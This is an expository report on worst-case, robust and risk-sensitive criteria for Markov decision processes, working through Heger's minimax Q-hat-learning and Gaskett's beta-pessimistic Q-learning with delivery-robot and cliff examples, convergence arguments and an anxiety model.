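# Worst-Case and Robust Criteria for Markov Decision Processes, and the Safe Policies They Give

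## Markov decision processes and what the average leaves out

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain outcomes. At each step a decision maker observes the state of a system, takes an action and collects a reward, and the system moves to a new state that depends partly on the action and partly on chance. Operations researchers developed the model in the late 1940s and the 1950s for problems such as inventory management. It is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Solving an MDP usually means finding the way of acting that collects the most reward on average. That average can be high even when a small share of runs end in disaster. Worst-case and robust criteria are alternatives for settings where those runs matter.

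### The model

In this report, an MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the decision maker takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. Each transition has a numerical reward r(s, a, s′). A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

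Discounting can represent the chance that the process ends, rather than an arbitrary preference for earlier rewards. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that 1 − γ can be the probability, at each step, that the process stops and gives no further reward, which is how the model worked in the 1950s. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call the effective horizon in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, then measures how far ahead rewards still matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps.

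A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Following a policy produces a run of states and rewards, and the discounted sum of those rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, is the return. The return is random, so the same policy from the same starting state can earn a lot on one run and very little on the next. The average return over all possible runs is the expected return, and the expectation criterion is to choose the policy with the highest expected return. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) uses "return" for the average itself, which is awkward when the question is how far a single run can fall below that average.

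### The Bellman equation

Even a small MDP has too many policies to try one by one. With 20 states and 10 actions there are 10²⁰ ways to assign an action to each state. Richard Bellman's dynamic programming gets round this by working with values instead of whole policies. Write Q(s, a) for the Q-value of action a in state s, here the expected return from taking a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. These optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

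Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum over next states s′ averages over random outcomes, and the maximum over next actions a′ selects the decision maker's best choice. Most alternatives to the expectation criterion change one of these two operations.

Q appears on both sides of the equation, so we need to check whether a solution exists and whether it is unique. The right-hand side defines the Bellman operator, which takes any table of guessed Q-values and returns a new table. If two input tables differ by at most d in every entry, their largest values in any next state also differ by at most d, and so do the averages of those values over next states. The rewards are the same for both tables, so they cancel when we subtract one output from the other. The averages are multiplied by γ, so the two output tables differ by at most γd.

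An operator that shrinks distances by a fixed factor below one is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction has exactly one fixed point. Here the fixed point is the table of optimal Q-values. The theorem also gives a method for finding it, value iteration, which starts from any table and applies the operator repeatedly. After k rounds the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. With γ = 0.9 and an initial error of 100, 66 rounds bring every entry to within 0.1 of its optimal value, however many states there are, though each round takes longer with more states.

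Once the table of Q-values is correct, we can act well by taking an action with the highest Q-value in each state. Grand-Clément proves that no policy does better on average, even if it randomises or remembers the whole history. Suppose someone follows another policy for one step and then receives the optimal value of the state reached. That step cannot beat the best single action, because a weighted average of Q-values never exceeds the largest. The same holds over any number of steps, and as that number grows, discounting shrinks any later gain towards zero. A single highest-Q-value policy is also optimal from every starting state. Other criteria do not guarantee that such a simple policy is optimal, or that one policy is optimal from every starting state.

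### Learning the values from experience

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis of 1989 introduced Q-learning, which does without them. The learner keeps a table of estimates. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The bracketed term is the value the Bellman equation would give if the observed next state were the only possible one. It is a noisy sample of the equation's right-hand side, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the update as a moving average of such samples. Averaging over many visits replaces weighting by the missing probabilities.

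Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, each state-action pair has its own entry, every action is tried infinitely often in every state, and the learning rates shrink at the right speed. For each entry, the rates must sum to infinity, so that any bad initial guess can be corrected, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies away. The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements. With these rates, the estimate for a one-step gamble is the average of the payoffs so far.

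The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one past step, with its state, action, reward, next state and learning rate, and the cards are stacked in order with the latest on top. To take action a in state s, the player deals from the top until a card matches both, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with the cards underneath. On tails, the player keeps dealing. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the learner's initial guess at the value. After n steps, the learner's table is exactly the table of optimal values for the game with n cards. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities approach those of the real process, so the learner's values approach the real process's optimal values.

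Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, gave a computer-checked proof of convergence for the version of the rule now in common use, where the learning rate depends on the time step and not on the number of visits to the entry. Convergence does not guarantee speed, and Chen and colleagues report that in some regimes standard Q-learning needs more data than the best possible method. A more important limit for this report is that, in terms of the card game, a disaster the learner has never experienced is not in the deck, so it has no effect on the values.

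### Two routes

We can compare criteria with a small example. A robot must make a delivery by one of two routes. The slow route always gives a return of 6. The fast route gives 10 with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 the robot crashes and the return is −100. Without discounting (γ = 1), the contraction argument no longer applies, but Watkins and Dayan sketch why Q-learning still converges when every run is sure to end. Here, every run ends after a single choice.

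The expected return of the fast route is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. This is higher than the slow route's 6, so the expectation criterion selects the fast route. For the slow route to have the higher expected return, the crash probability would have to exceed about 3.6% with the penalty held at 100, or the penalty would have to exceed 390 with the probability held at 1%.

Grand-Clément notes a standard simplification under the expectation criterion, which is to replace rewards that depend on the next state with their averages. The optimal policies stay the same. In this example, the fast route then has a certain reward of 8.9, although no run ever earns 8.9. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish a route that crashes one time in a hundred from one that never crashes if their average rewards are equal.

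Sometimes that is reasonable. A company that sends out 10,000 such robots a year will earn about 89,000 on the fast route and 60,000 on the slow one. Chance might move the first figure by a thousand or two, which is far too little to close the gap. There will be about 100 crashes, and if each really costs 100 and the total is all anyone cares about, the fast route is the right choice. The case for the fast route is much weaker for a single delivery, or when a crash harms somebody whom the other 9,900 deliveries do not compensate.

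For a single choice, the average can reflect any consistent attitude to risk through the values given to the final outcomes. If −100 understates how bad a crash is, we can enter −1,000; the fast route then averages −0.1 and the slow one wins. This works less well over many steps, because rewards arrive one at a time and add up, whereas an attitude to risk usually concerns the total. Someone who could absorb one loss of 50 but would be ruined by two cannot express this by assigning a value to each loss separately. They would have to include the running total in the state, which could make the problem much larger. The designer also has to choose the number. In the example the decision flips when a crash is valued at −390, so a designer who can only place the value somewhere between −300 and −500 still doesn't know which route to take.

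A learner that estimates the value of each route from its own trips can err in either direction. The chance of making 100 trips on the fast route without a crash is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so more than a third of learners with that much experience would value the route at 10. If the first crash instead comes within the first 27 trips, the plain average drops below 6 and the slow route looks better for a while. Endless repetition would correct both errors, but a real robot would crash repeatedly in the process.

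### Two kinds of uncertainty

So far we have treated the 1% as known. Even so, the robot may crash, because the process is random. García and Fernández call this inherent uncertainty and distinguish it from parameter uncertainty, where the decision maker does not know the transition probabilities or rewards exactly. Other authors call the second kind epistemic uncertainty, and its plainest name is model uncertainty.

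Suppose the 1% crash rate came from a test of 100 trips with one crash. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate then runs from almost zero to about 5.4%. At the top of that range, the fast route averages only about 4, which is worse than the slow route. The break-even rate of 3.6% lies well inside the interval, so the test is too small to show which route has the higher expected return. If the test instead had 10,000 trips and 100 crashes, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%, and the fast route would have the higher average at every rate in it. The extra trips remove almost all the model uncertainty but leave the inherent uncertainty unchanged, so the robot still crashes about once in every hundred trips.

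Model errors are harder to reason about in a longer process, because a policy's value depends on products of many transition probabilities. Grand-Clément warns that a policy that performs well for the estimated probabilities may not perform well for similar ones. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) say it is well documented that wrong parameters can severely degrade a policy's performance, and they name healthcare and vehicle routing as high-stakes areas.

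The two kinds of uncertainty lead to different worst cases. For inherent uncertainty, the worst case is the worst run the known process could produce, and the criterion uses no average. For model uncertainty, it is the lowest average under any plausible model, which is the idea of a robust MDP. In the example, the fast route is worth −100 by the first criterion and about 4 by the second with the 100-trip interval, so both favor the slow route. After the 10,000-trip test, the first value is still −100 but the second rises to about 8.7, and only the first criterion still favors the slow route. The two methods can't simply be combined to handle both kinds of uncertainty at once. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) attributes this to the Bellman equations behind the usual robust methods, which need not hold once a general measure of risk replaces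 the average.

### A map of the criteria

García and Fernández sort the criteria used in safe reinforcement learning into four groups. Worst-case criteria rank policies by their return in the worst scenario, under either kind of uncertainty. Risk-sensitive criteria use a parameter to balance return against risk, either in an exponential function of the return or as the weight on a penalty for risk. Constrained criteria maximize the expected return but require some other quantity, such as an expected cost, to stay within a limit. The fourth group holds the other criteria, including measures from finance such as value at risk.

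The survey classifies Borkar inconsistently. Its introduction groups Borkar with Heger and Gaskett as authors who transform the criterion to take in the "worst-outcome", but its table lists Heger and Gaskett under the worst case and Borkar under exponential functions, within the risk-sensitive group. The table's classification is more accurate, because an exponential criterion gives extra weight to bad outcomes while still taking account of good outcomes and of how probable each outcome is. Two later surveys also cite Heger for the worst case and Borkar for risk sensitivity: *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, by Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026). The second adds that the constrained approach has become the prevalent one in the field.

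Planning against the worst case is older than reinforcement learning. In game theory, a minimax player chooses the strategy with the best result when the opponent replies as harmfully as possible. Lloyd Shapley extended this idea to processes with states and transitions in 1953, 36 years before Watkins's thesis, in his work on stochastic games, which Grand-Clément describes as a two-player version of the MDP. Engineers in robust control also came to plan for the worst case, because they needed controllers that keep working when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong.

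## Heger's worst-outcome criterion and its learning rule

Matthias Heger brought the minimax idea into reinforcement learning. In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) argued that the expected value can be a misleading basis for decisions and that most researchers in the field had not yet considered the alternatives. Heger proposed ranking policies by the worst return they can produce, and gave dynamic programming algorithms for a known model and a learning rule, Q̂-learning (read "Q-hat"), for an unknown one. The original formulas minimize costs, so treating rewards as negative costs swaps every maximum and minimum.

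### The lowest possible return

If a process ends after a fixed number of steps, a policy's worst-case return is the lowest return among the runs that have positive probability under that policy. García and Fernández write an expectation inside this minimum, but they take it over one fixed run, so it equals that run's return.

In a process that never ends, every individual run may have probability zero, just as any particular infinite sequence of coin tosses does. So we can call a run possible if each of its steps has positive probability.

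Suppose the robot in the two-route example makes deliveries forever, with γ = 0.9, and its owner replaces it after each crash in time for the next delivery. Always taking the slow route returns 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. Always taking the fast route returns 89 on average, but its worst run is a crash on every delivery, which returns −1,000. The first 22 crashes account for about 90% of that loss, and the chance of 22 crashes in a row is 1 in 10⁴⁴. The worst-case return is still −1,000, because returns arbitrarily close to −1,000 have positive probability.

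### A Bellman equation without probabilities

To find the worst-case value of taking action a in state s, consider the support, the set of next states that have positive probability. If the process moves to s′, the decision maker collects r(s, a, s′) and carries on from there. What can happen after s′ does not depend on how the process got there, so the worst run from s′ is always among the possible continuations. The worst total through s′ is therefore the reward plus γ times the worst return from s′, and the worst total overall is the smallest of these across the support. The decision maker sees which s′ has come up before acting again, and so can pick the best action there. This gives

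Q̂(s, a) = min [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

where the minimum runs over all s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0, and the maximum over the next actions a′.

This equation differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in taking the minimum over next states instead of the average. The only thing that matters about each next state's probability is whether it is zero. Q̂ is the same whether a crash happens on half of all trips or on one in a billion, but lowering the chance from one in a billion to zero can change Q̂ greatly.

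For the repeated deliveries, the best worst-case return is 60, so the slow route has Q̂ = 6 + 0.9 × 60 = 60. For the fast route, Q̂ is the smaller of 10 + 54 and −100 + 54, which is −46. This is the return from one fast delivery that ends in a crash, followed by slow deliveries forever. It is far above −1,000 because the maximum in the equation selects the action with the best worst-case return at every later delivery.

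The contraction argument for the ordinary equation also works here, because if two lists of numbers differ by at most d in each position, their minima also differ by at most d. The new equation therefore has exactly one solution, and value iteration finds it with the same error bound as before.

A policy that takes an action with the highest Q̂ in each state is optimal from every starting state. Randomizing cannot improve on it, because a policy that chooses randomly between two actions may pick the worse one, and the worst-case return includes that possibility. By contrast, Littman and Szepesvári (1996) note in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* that in games where both players move at once, the best policies are sometimes random, because a player has to avoid being second-guessed. For a single starting state, the criterion does not require choosing the highest Q̂ everywhere. After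 a lucky step, a policy could take an action with a lower Q̂ and keep the same worst case, as long as the return never fell below it.

We can think of the minimum in Heger's equation as an opponent who sees the chosen action and then picks the next state. This opponent controls only the outcome of chance, and the decision maker still chooses every later action. Some descriptions of the method use a stronger opponent. For example, *SQT* (2024) introduces the method with a malicious adversary who could take over control in the next state.

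Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study Heger's objective for runs of fixed length and call it Worst Path RL. Their step-by-step equation gives exactly the lowest total reward of any possible run, because a minimum of minima is the overall minimum. Many other risk measures lack this property. For instance, averaging the worst 5% of outcomes at each step doesn't generally give the average of the worst 5% of total returns.

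### The three-state example

García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's with three states and two policies, π and μ, and the figures here follow their account.

| Policy | Expected return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| μ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

The term 2γ is the same in every value, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The average return of μ equals its lowest return, so μ must earn the same on every run. Ignoring that term, μ always returns 310, while the other policy averages 311 but can return as little as 44. The expectation criterion selects the other policy because its average is one unit higher, while the worst-outcome criterion selects μ because its lowest return is 266 units higher.

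Most people would choose μ, I suspect, but the numbers are kind to the criterion.

 

If μ always returned 45 instead of 310, the worst-outcome criterion would still select it, giving up 266 units of average return to improve the worst case by one unit. The totals also do not determine how likely the bad outcome is. The worst case of π is 44 whether that outcome occurs in one run out of ten, with the other runs averaging about 341, or in one run out of a thousand, with the others averaging about 311.3.

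In the two-route example with a single delivery, the criterion selects the slow route, which lowers the average return from 8.9 to 6 but raises the worst case from −100 to 6. It would select the slow route as long as that route's certain return was above −100, however small the chance of a crash on the fast one.

### Q̂-learning

The equation needs no probabilities, but it does need the support and the rewards. Q̂-learning does without both. Like Q-learning, it changes one table entry after each step:

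Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′) )

The second term is the same sample that ordinary Q-learning uses. If the sample is lower than the current entry, it replaces the entry. Otherwise the entry stays the same. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, points out that the rule needs no learning rate. Q-learning needs one because it averages lucky and unlucky samples, while this rule keeps only the lowest value.

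Suppose the task is a single delivery and both entries start at 20. The first slow trip lowers the slow entry to 6, where it stays. The first safe fast trip lowers the fast entry to 10, and further safe trips don't change it. The first crash lowers the fast entry to −100 permanently.

When deliveries repeat, the learning rule uses the table's existing estimates to update it. No run can return more than 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so 100 is a safe starting value.

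| Event | Sample | Slow entry | Fast entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | 100 |
| Slow delivery | 6 + 0.9 × 100 = 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Fast delivery, no crash | 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Fast delivery, crash | −100 + 0.9 × 100 = −10 | 96 | −10 |
| Slow delivery | 6 + 0.9 × 96 = 92.4 | 92.4 | −10 |
| 38 more slow deliveries | | 60.6 | −10 |

The slow entry keeps falling, although every slow delivery goes equally well, because each sample includes an estimate of future value that is still too high. The fast entry stops at −10, above its true value of −46, and only another crash would lower it. This error doesn't change which route is chosen, because −10 is already below any value the slow entry can reach.

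In general, if an action's entry starts high enough, it never drops below the action's true worst-case value. Once the entry is lower than another action's settled value, its action cannot turn out to be better. A learner that always takes the action with the highest entry can therefore find the best choices in the states it keeps visiting. In ordinary Q-learning, early bad luck can push a good action's entry below the others, and the learner then has to explore deliberately to correct it. Littman and Szepesvári describe Heger's rule as a generalization of LRTA*, Richard Korf's 1990 search method, which revises its estimates of the distance to a goal while moving towards it.

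Because the rule only moves values down, it cannot correct an entry that is too low. Programmers often fill a new Q-table with zeros. Under Q̂-learning, two safe routes worth 6 and 8 would then both stay at 0, and the table would never show which is better.

Bad data causes the same trouble later on. Suppose a faulty sensor records −1,000 on one slow delivery. The slow route's entry falls to −1,000 and stays there, so the fast route looks better even after a crash lowers its entry to −100. One false reading commits the robot to the route where it crashes, even though the rule is meant to be cautious. A plain average over 1,000 slow deliveries, one of them misread, would be about 5 and would keep rising with more correct readings.

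Measurement noise is also a problem. If readings of the slow route's reward follow a bell curve centered on 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of a thousand readings will typically be about 2.8 and the lowest of a million about 1.1, and the minimum can keep falling without limit as readings accumulate. The table's entries also don't rise when conditions improve. If engineers repair the dangerous stretch of the fast route, its entry stays at −100 until somebody resets it.

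### Why the values converge

Q̂-learning converges with probability 1 to the solution of the worst-case Bellman equation if γ is below 1, the table and the rewards are finite, every entry starts at or above its true value, and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

Suppose that every entry is at or above its true value. The next sample uses values for s′ that are at least the true ones, so the sample is at least the true worst total through s′. That total is at least the minimum across the support, which is the entry's true value. The old entry and the sample are both at or above the true value, so the smaller of them, which becomes the new entry, is too. By induction, no entry ever falls below its true value. Since entries also never rise, each one converges.

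The remaining step is to show that the limit is not too high. If the learner takes an action infinitely often, then with probability 1 every next state in its support comes up infinitely often. The limit cannot exceed the sample from any of those next states, so it cannot exceed their minimum. Applying the Bellman operator to the limit table therefore gives a table that is at least as high everywhere. Lower inputs to this operator never produce higher outputs, so the inequality still holds when the operator is applied repeatedly. Repeated application converges to the true values, so the limit is at or below them. Since it is also at or above them, it equals them.

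Littman and Szepesvári give a proof that covers Heger's rule as one case in a much larger family. Their generalized MDP does not fix how the Bellman equation summarizes values over next states or over actions. Averaging over next states and maximizing over actions gives an ordinary MDP. Replacing the average with a minimum over the next states that have positive probability gives Heger's criterion. Minimizing over actions in the states where an opponent moves gives a two-player game.

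The generalized equation has exactly one solution if γ is below 1 and both operations are non-expansions. An operation is a non-expansion if changing each input by at most d changes the output by at most d. The maximum, minimum, mean and median are non-expansions, as are fixed weighted averages of them. The mode is not, and neither is a Boltzmann average, whose weights depend exponentially on the values being averaged.

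Their convergence theorem covers a learner that updates one entry at a time, using next-state values that are themselves still wrong. It assumes that the learner would find the right answer if given the correct next-state values. Let G be the weight an update leaves on the old entry, and F the factor by which errors in next-state values pass into the new one. Under that assumption, the table converges if F ≤ γ(1 − G) and the product of successive Gs shrinks to zero, so that the starting guess eventually has no influence. For an entry that Q-learning updates at rate α, G is 1 − α and F is γα, which meets the condition on F with equality.

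Heger's rule does not take this form directly, because it ignores some samples and fully accepts others. Littman and Szepesvári therefore compare it with a slower learner that updates only when the worst possible next state comes up. The slower learner's table stays above the Q̂ table and converges to the true values, so the Q̂ table must come down to them too. Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, later applied the same approach to several kinds of learning, including risk-sensitive learning. These results concern tables with a separate entry for each state and action. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, analyzed how much performance suffers when the values are approximate.

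A learner can also build a model first and then solve the worst-case equation. Littman and Szepesvári show that this converges too, provided that the estimated support eventually matches the true support exactly. The simplest way to achieve this is to give probability zero to any transition the learner has not yet observed. The common statistical practice of adding a small positive probability to every unseen outcome would fail here, because the minimum would then run over every state in the model. With a stored model, unlike with Q̂-learning, an engineer who finds a faulty record can delete it and recompute the values.

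### How long a crash can stay hidden

García and Fernández call the Q̂ value "essentially a lower bound on value". This is true of the finished table, since no run of the resulting policy returns less. But during learning the entries approach the true worst case from above, so any of them may still be too optimistic, and a half-trained table gives no guarantee.

In the two-route example with single deliveries, the fast route's entry stays at 10 until the first crash, which is higher even than the route's true average of 8.9. The chance of seeing no crash is 37% over 100 fast trips and 5% over 300, and it takes 459 trips to fall below 1%. If the crash rate were one in ten thousand, that would take about 46,000 trips. The probabilities don't affect the final values, but they still determine how long the values take to learn.

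A learner that always takes the route with the higher entry will keep to the fast route until it crashes, then switch permanently to the slow one, so it crashes exactly once. That may be acceptable for a cheap robot or in a simulator, but not in applications that must avoid even one crash. García and Fernández point out more generally that a learner exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can recognize that state as bad, so avoiding such visits altogether requires outside knowledge.

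This criterion can require little outside knowledge. A designer who knows that the fast route can lead to a crash, and that a crash gives a reward of −100, can enter −100 in the table at the start. The designer doesn't need to know whether the chance of a crash is 1% or 0.001%, which is usually much harder to find out.

Du and colleagues measure learning by regret, which here is the total shortfall in worst-case value over all the runs so far. Their algorithm for the worst-path objective keeps regret below a constant however many runs there are, whereas their bound for the ordinary average grows with the square root of the number of runs. The difference makes sense, because the learner doesn't need to keep refining its estimate of a minimum once it has seen the outcomes that determine it. But the constant can be large. In our example, every fast trip adds 106 to the regret, whether or not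 it ends in a crash, so the learner that switches after its first crash accumulates an average regret of 10,600. At a crash rate of one in ten thousand, the average would be over a million.

It is also hard to know when to stop learning. Du and colleagues explain that they cannot construct confidence intervals under a minimum, and they leave identifying the best policy for future work. After 300 safe trips, we can be 95% confident that the crash rate is below about 1%. But no number of safe trips can show that it is zero, and the worst-outcome criterion distinguishes only between a crash rate of zero and any rate above zero, however small.

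### Ties and excessive caution

The criterion stops being useful when every action can lead to the same worst outcome. Suppose the slow route also has a one-in-a-million risk of a crash. Its worst-case return is then −100, the same as the fast route's, so the criterion ranks the two routes equally even though a crash is 10,000 times as likely on the fast route. In longer processes, all policies have the same worst-case return if every action in every state has some chance of an immediate disaster that is worse than anything else that can happen.

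Breaking ties by expected return works well in some cases. If one route always returns 6 and another returns 6 or 60 with equal chance, both have a worst case of 6, and the tie-break correctly selects the second. In the lorry example, however, it selects the fast route, which is the choice the worst-outcome criterion was meant to prevent. Small differences between worst cases are a bigger problem than exact ties. If a crash on the slow route loses 101 instead of 100, the fast route is strictly better under the criterion, even though it has a 1% chance of losing 100 and the slow route has only a one-in-a-million chance of losing 101.

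García and Fernández repeat a related objection from Mihatsch and Neuneier, that the criterion is too restrictive because it takes account of severe but extremely rare events that may never occur. The two-route example supports this objection. In a real delivery network, practically every route has some conceivable accident, so a modeler has to leave some accidents out to rank the routes at all. Doing so amounts to setting an informal probability threshold outside the criterion. Heger had already proposed a more explicit version, the α-value, which disregards returns so low that they occur with probability less than α.

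García and Fernández also say that Q̂-learning and the minimax criterion are useful when avoiding risk is imperative. This seems fair if some available action rules out the disaster, as the slow route does in the original example. The criterion then selects that action without any estimate of how likely the disaster is. If no action rules it out, someone strongly averse to risk has reason to make the disaster as unlikely as possible, which requires knowing the probabilities. Even where a safe course exists, Q̂-learning can be too pessimistic to be useful, as Chris Gaskett found in a test on a simulated cliff edge.

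## Gaskett's pessimism about one's own future actions

*Reinforcement Learning Under Circumstances Beyond Its Control* reports Gaskett's 2003 test of Q̂-learning in a stochastic cliff world, a grid in which a learner must travel from a start to a goal past a cliff and its moves don't always have the intended effect. The learner chose greedily, always taking the action with the highest entry and never exploring at random. Under these conditions Q̂-learning was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good, and the learner failed to reach the goal. This account follows García and Fernández's summary.

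Suppose a random move sometimes replaces the chosen one. Every action in a cell can then lead to every neighboring cell, so all the actions have the same support and the same Q̂. The Q̂ table is correct, but it does not show which action is most likely to move the agent toward the goal.

In other cases the learner ends up not moving at all. If both routes carry even a tiny risk of a crash and the delivery robot can stay at the depot for a return of 0, it ends up staying there, and no number of safe trips would change this.

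### β-pessimistic Q-learning

Gaskett's remedy was β-pessimistic Q-learning, which changes one entry after each step as follows:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · ( (1 − β) · max Q(s′, a′) + β · min Q(s′, a′) ) ]

As before, α is the learning rate. The maximum and minimum are over the actions available in the next state s′. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of pessimism. The update is ordinary Q-learning when β = 0, and when β = 1 the sample values the next state by its lowest Q-value alone.

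García and Fernández print the update without subtracting the old entry, so each visit adds α times the sample. This must be a mistake, because with α = 0.1, the entry for a route that always returns 6 would grow by 0.6 on every trip, reach 60 after 100 trips and keep growing. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, use the same target but include the subtraction. The correct rule takes a moving average, so it recovers from a faulty reading that would permanently spoil a Q̂ table.

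*Balanced Q-learning* (2021) uses the same mixture of maximum and minimum for a purpose unrelated to safety, which is to correct a statistical bias. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. For example, if ten actions are all worth 0 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5 and the lowest about −1.5. Mixing in some of the lowest estimate therefore reduces the bias.

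### Bad choices and bad luck

Once the entries settle, they satisfy this equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · ( (1 − β) · max Q(s′, a′) + β · min Q(s′, a′) ) ]

Heger's equation replaces the average over next states with a minimum and assumes that the decision maker's later choices are the best available. Gaskett's equation keeps the average but assumes worse later choices. At β = 1, Q(s, a) is the average return from taking a now and then following the worst possible policy.

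Setting β = 1 does not turn the rule into the minimax algorithm, although García and Fernández say it does. In the two-route example, a single delivery ends after one choice, so β has no later action to affect. The fast route is worth 8.9 and the slow one 6 at every β, including 1, so the rule selects the fast route, whereas Heger's criterion selects the slow one.

The two criteria can also disagree the other way round. Suppose the fast route has no randomness but passes a cliff edge, where the robot can walk on for a return of 10 or step off for −100. A robot that chooses well will walk on, so Heger's value for the fast route is 10. Gaskett's value at β = 1 is −100. Heger's criterion therefore selects the fast route, while Gaskett's rule selects the slow one.

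The two rules are easy to confuse because both contain a minimum. *SQT* has another version of this confusion, stating Heger's rule in terms of costs and labeling the minimum over next actions "pessimistic", even though the action with the lowest cost is the best one.

β-pessimism also fits awkwardly under inherent uncertainty, where García and Fernández's table puts it next to Heger's method. At the cliff edge there is no chance in the process at all, and β still changes the decision. Klima and colleagues place their own version between two of the survey's categories, the worst case under parameter uncertainty and the weighted sum of return and risk.

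*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses the name "β-pessimistic" for an agent quite different from Gaskett's. This agent takes the most probable models of the world until they cover a share β of its belief, then maximizes its average reward under the worst of them.

### How β changes the choice

With γ = 1, the cliff edge is worth (1 − β) × 10 + β × (−100), or 10 − 110β. The slow route is worth 6, so it is better when β exceeds 4/110, about 0.036. This threshold equals the break-even crash probability in the original example, because β enters the value as a probability of stepping off would.

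Pessimism builds up over a sequence of choices. If the fast route passes ten edges in a row and the agent has the same option to step off at each, the chance of passing them all is (1 − β)¹⁰, and the route's value is 110(1 − β)¹⁰ − 100.

| β | Fast route, one edge | Fast route, ten edges | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 8.9 | −0.5 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | −34.1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | −45 | −99.9 | 6 |
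| 1 | −100 | −100 | 6 |

With ten edges, the slow route has the higher value once β exceeds about 0.0037. This probably explains another of Gaskett's results. García and Fernández report that at β = 0.5 the learner was as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, although it did reach the goal in some cases. At that β, the chance that ten choices in a row are all good is less than one in a thousand. Useful values of β are likely to be much smaller, and they depend on how many choices a run contains.

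A second difficulty is that adding or removing an action the robot has no reason to take can change its choices elsewhere. Suppose the slow route crosses a bridge, and the designer gives the robot an action that drives it off the bridge for −100. The slow route is now worth 6 − 106β. The fast route with one edge is still worth 10 − 110β, which is higher for every β below 1, so pessimism no longer makes the robot take the slow route. The extra action would not change how the expectation criterion or Heger's ranks the routes.

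The learner also needs an accurate value for the bad action. If the table starts at zero and the robot never steps off the edge, the minimum there is 0, the fast route has an estimated value of 10 − 10β, and the slow route has a higher estimate only when β exceeds 0.4. As with Q̂-learning, the robot must step off the edge at least once, or the learner must be given the value of doing so.

Someone who follows the finished table picks the best entry at every step, so their later choices are better than those assumed in computing the table. The policy's expected return is therefore never below the table's value, though this guarantee does not cover the worst run. With one edge and β = 0.01, the table values the fast route at 8.9, while a robot that always walks on earns 10.

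### Threats that spread

A 2020 model of anxiety is based on Gaskett's value function. People who trust themselves to avoid a danger later have little reason to avoid it now. In the model, anxious people lack this trust and value their options as if they will sometimes make the worst choice later.

A simple calculation shows what follows. Suppose somebody stands in a long corridor with a danger at one end that is worth −10 and ends the run. Each step leads either towards the danger or away from it, and there are no other rewards. With β = 0, every position is worth 0, because the person can always walk away. With β above 0, a position d steps from the danger is worth −10xᵈ, where x is the smaller solution of

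x = γ · ( (1 − β) · x² + β )

At γ = 0.95 and β = 0.5, x is about 0.72, so a position five steps away is worth about −2.0, compared with about −7.7 at β = 1. Raising β lowers the value of places far from the danger, even though the danger has not moved or become more likely, so a person who acts on these values will keep a wide distance. Similarly, fear in anxiety disorders spreads to harmless situations and leads to avoidance long before any threat is near.

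The model reproduces several laboratory findings. In one task, players earn money with each pump of a virtual balloon and lose their earnings if it bursts. More anxious players cash out earlier, and so do simulated players as β rises. Ordinary risk aversion could also explain this. More specific support comes from a task in which players collect points while a virtual predator approaches. More anxious players flee earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones. A fast predator attacks immediately, so there are no later choices to be pessimistic about. If anxiety were pessimism about luck in general, we would expect earlier flight from both.

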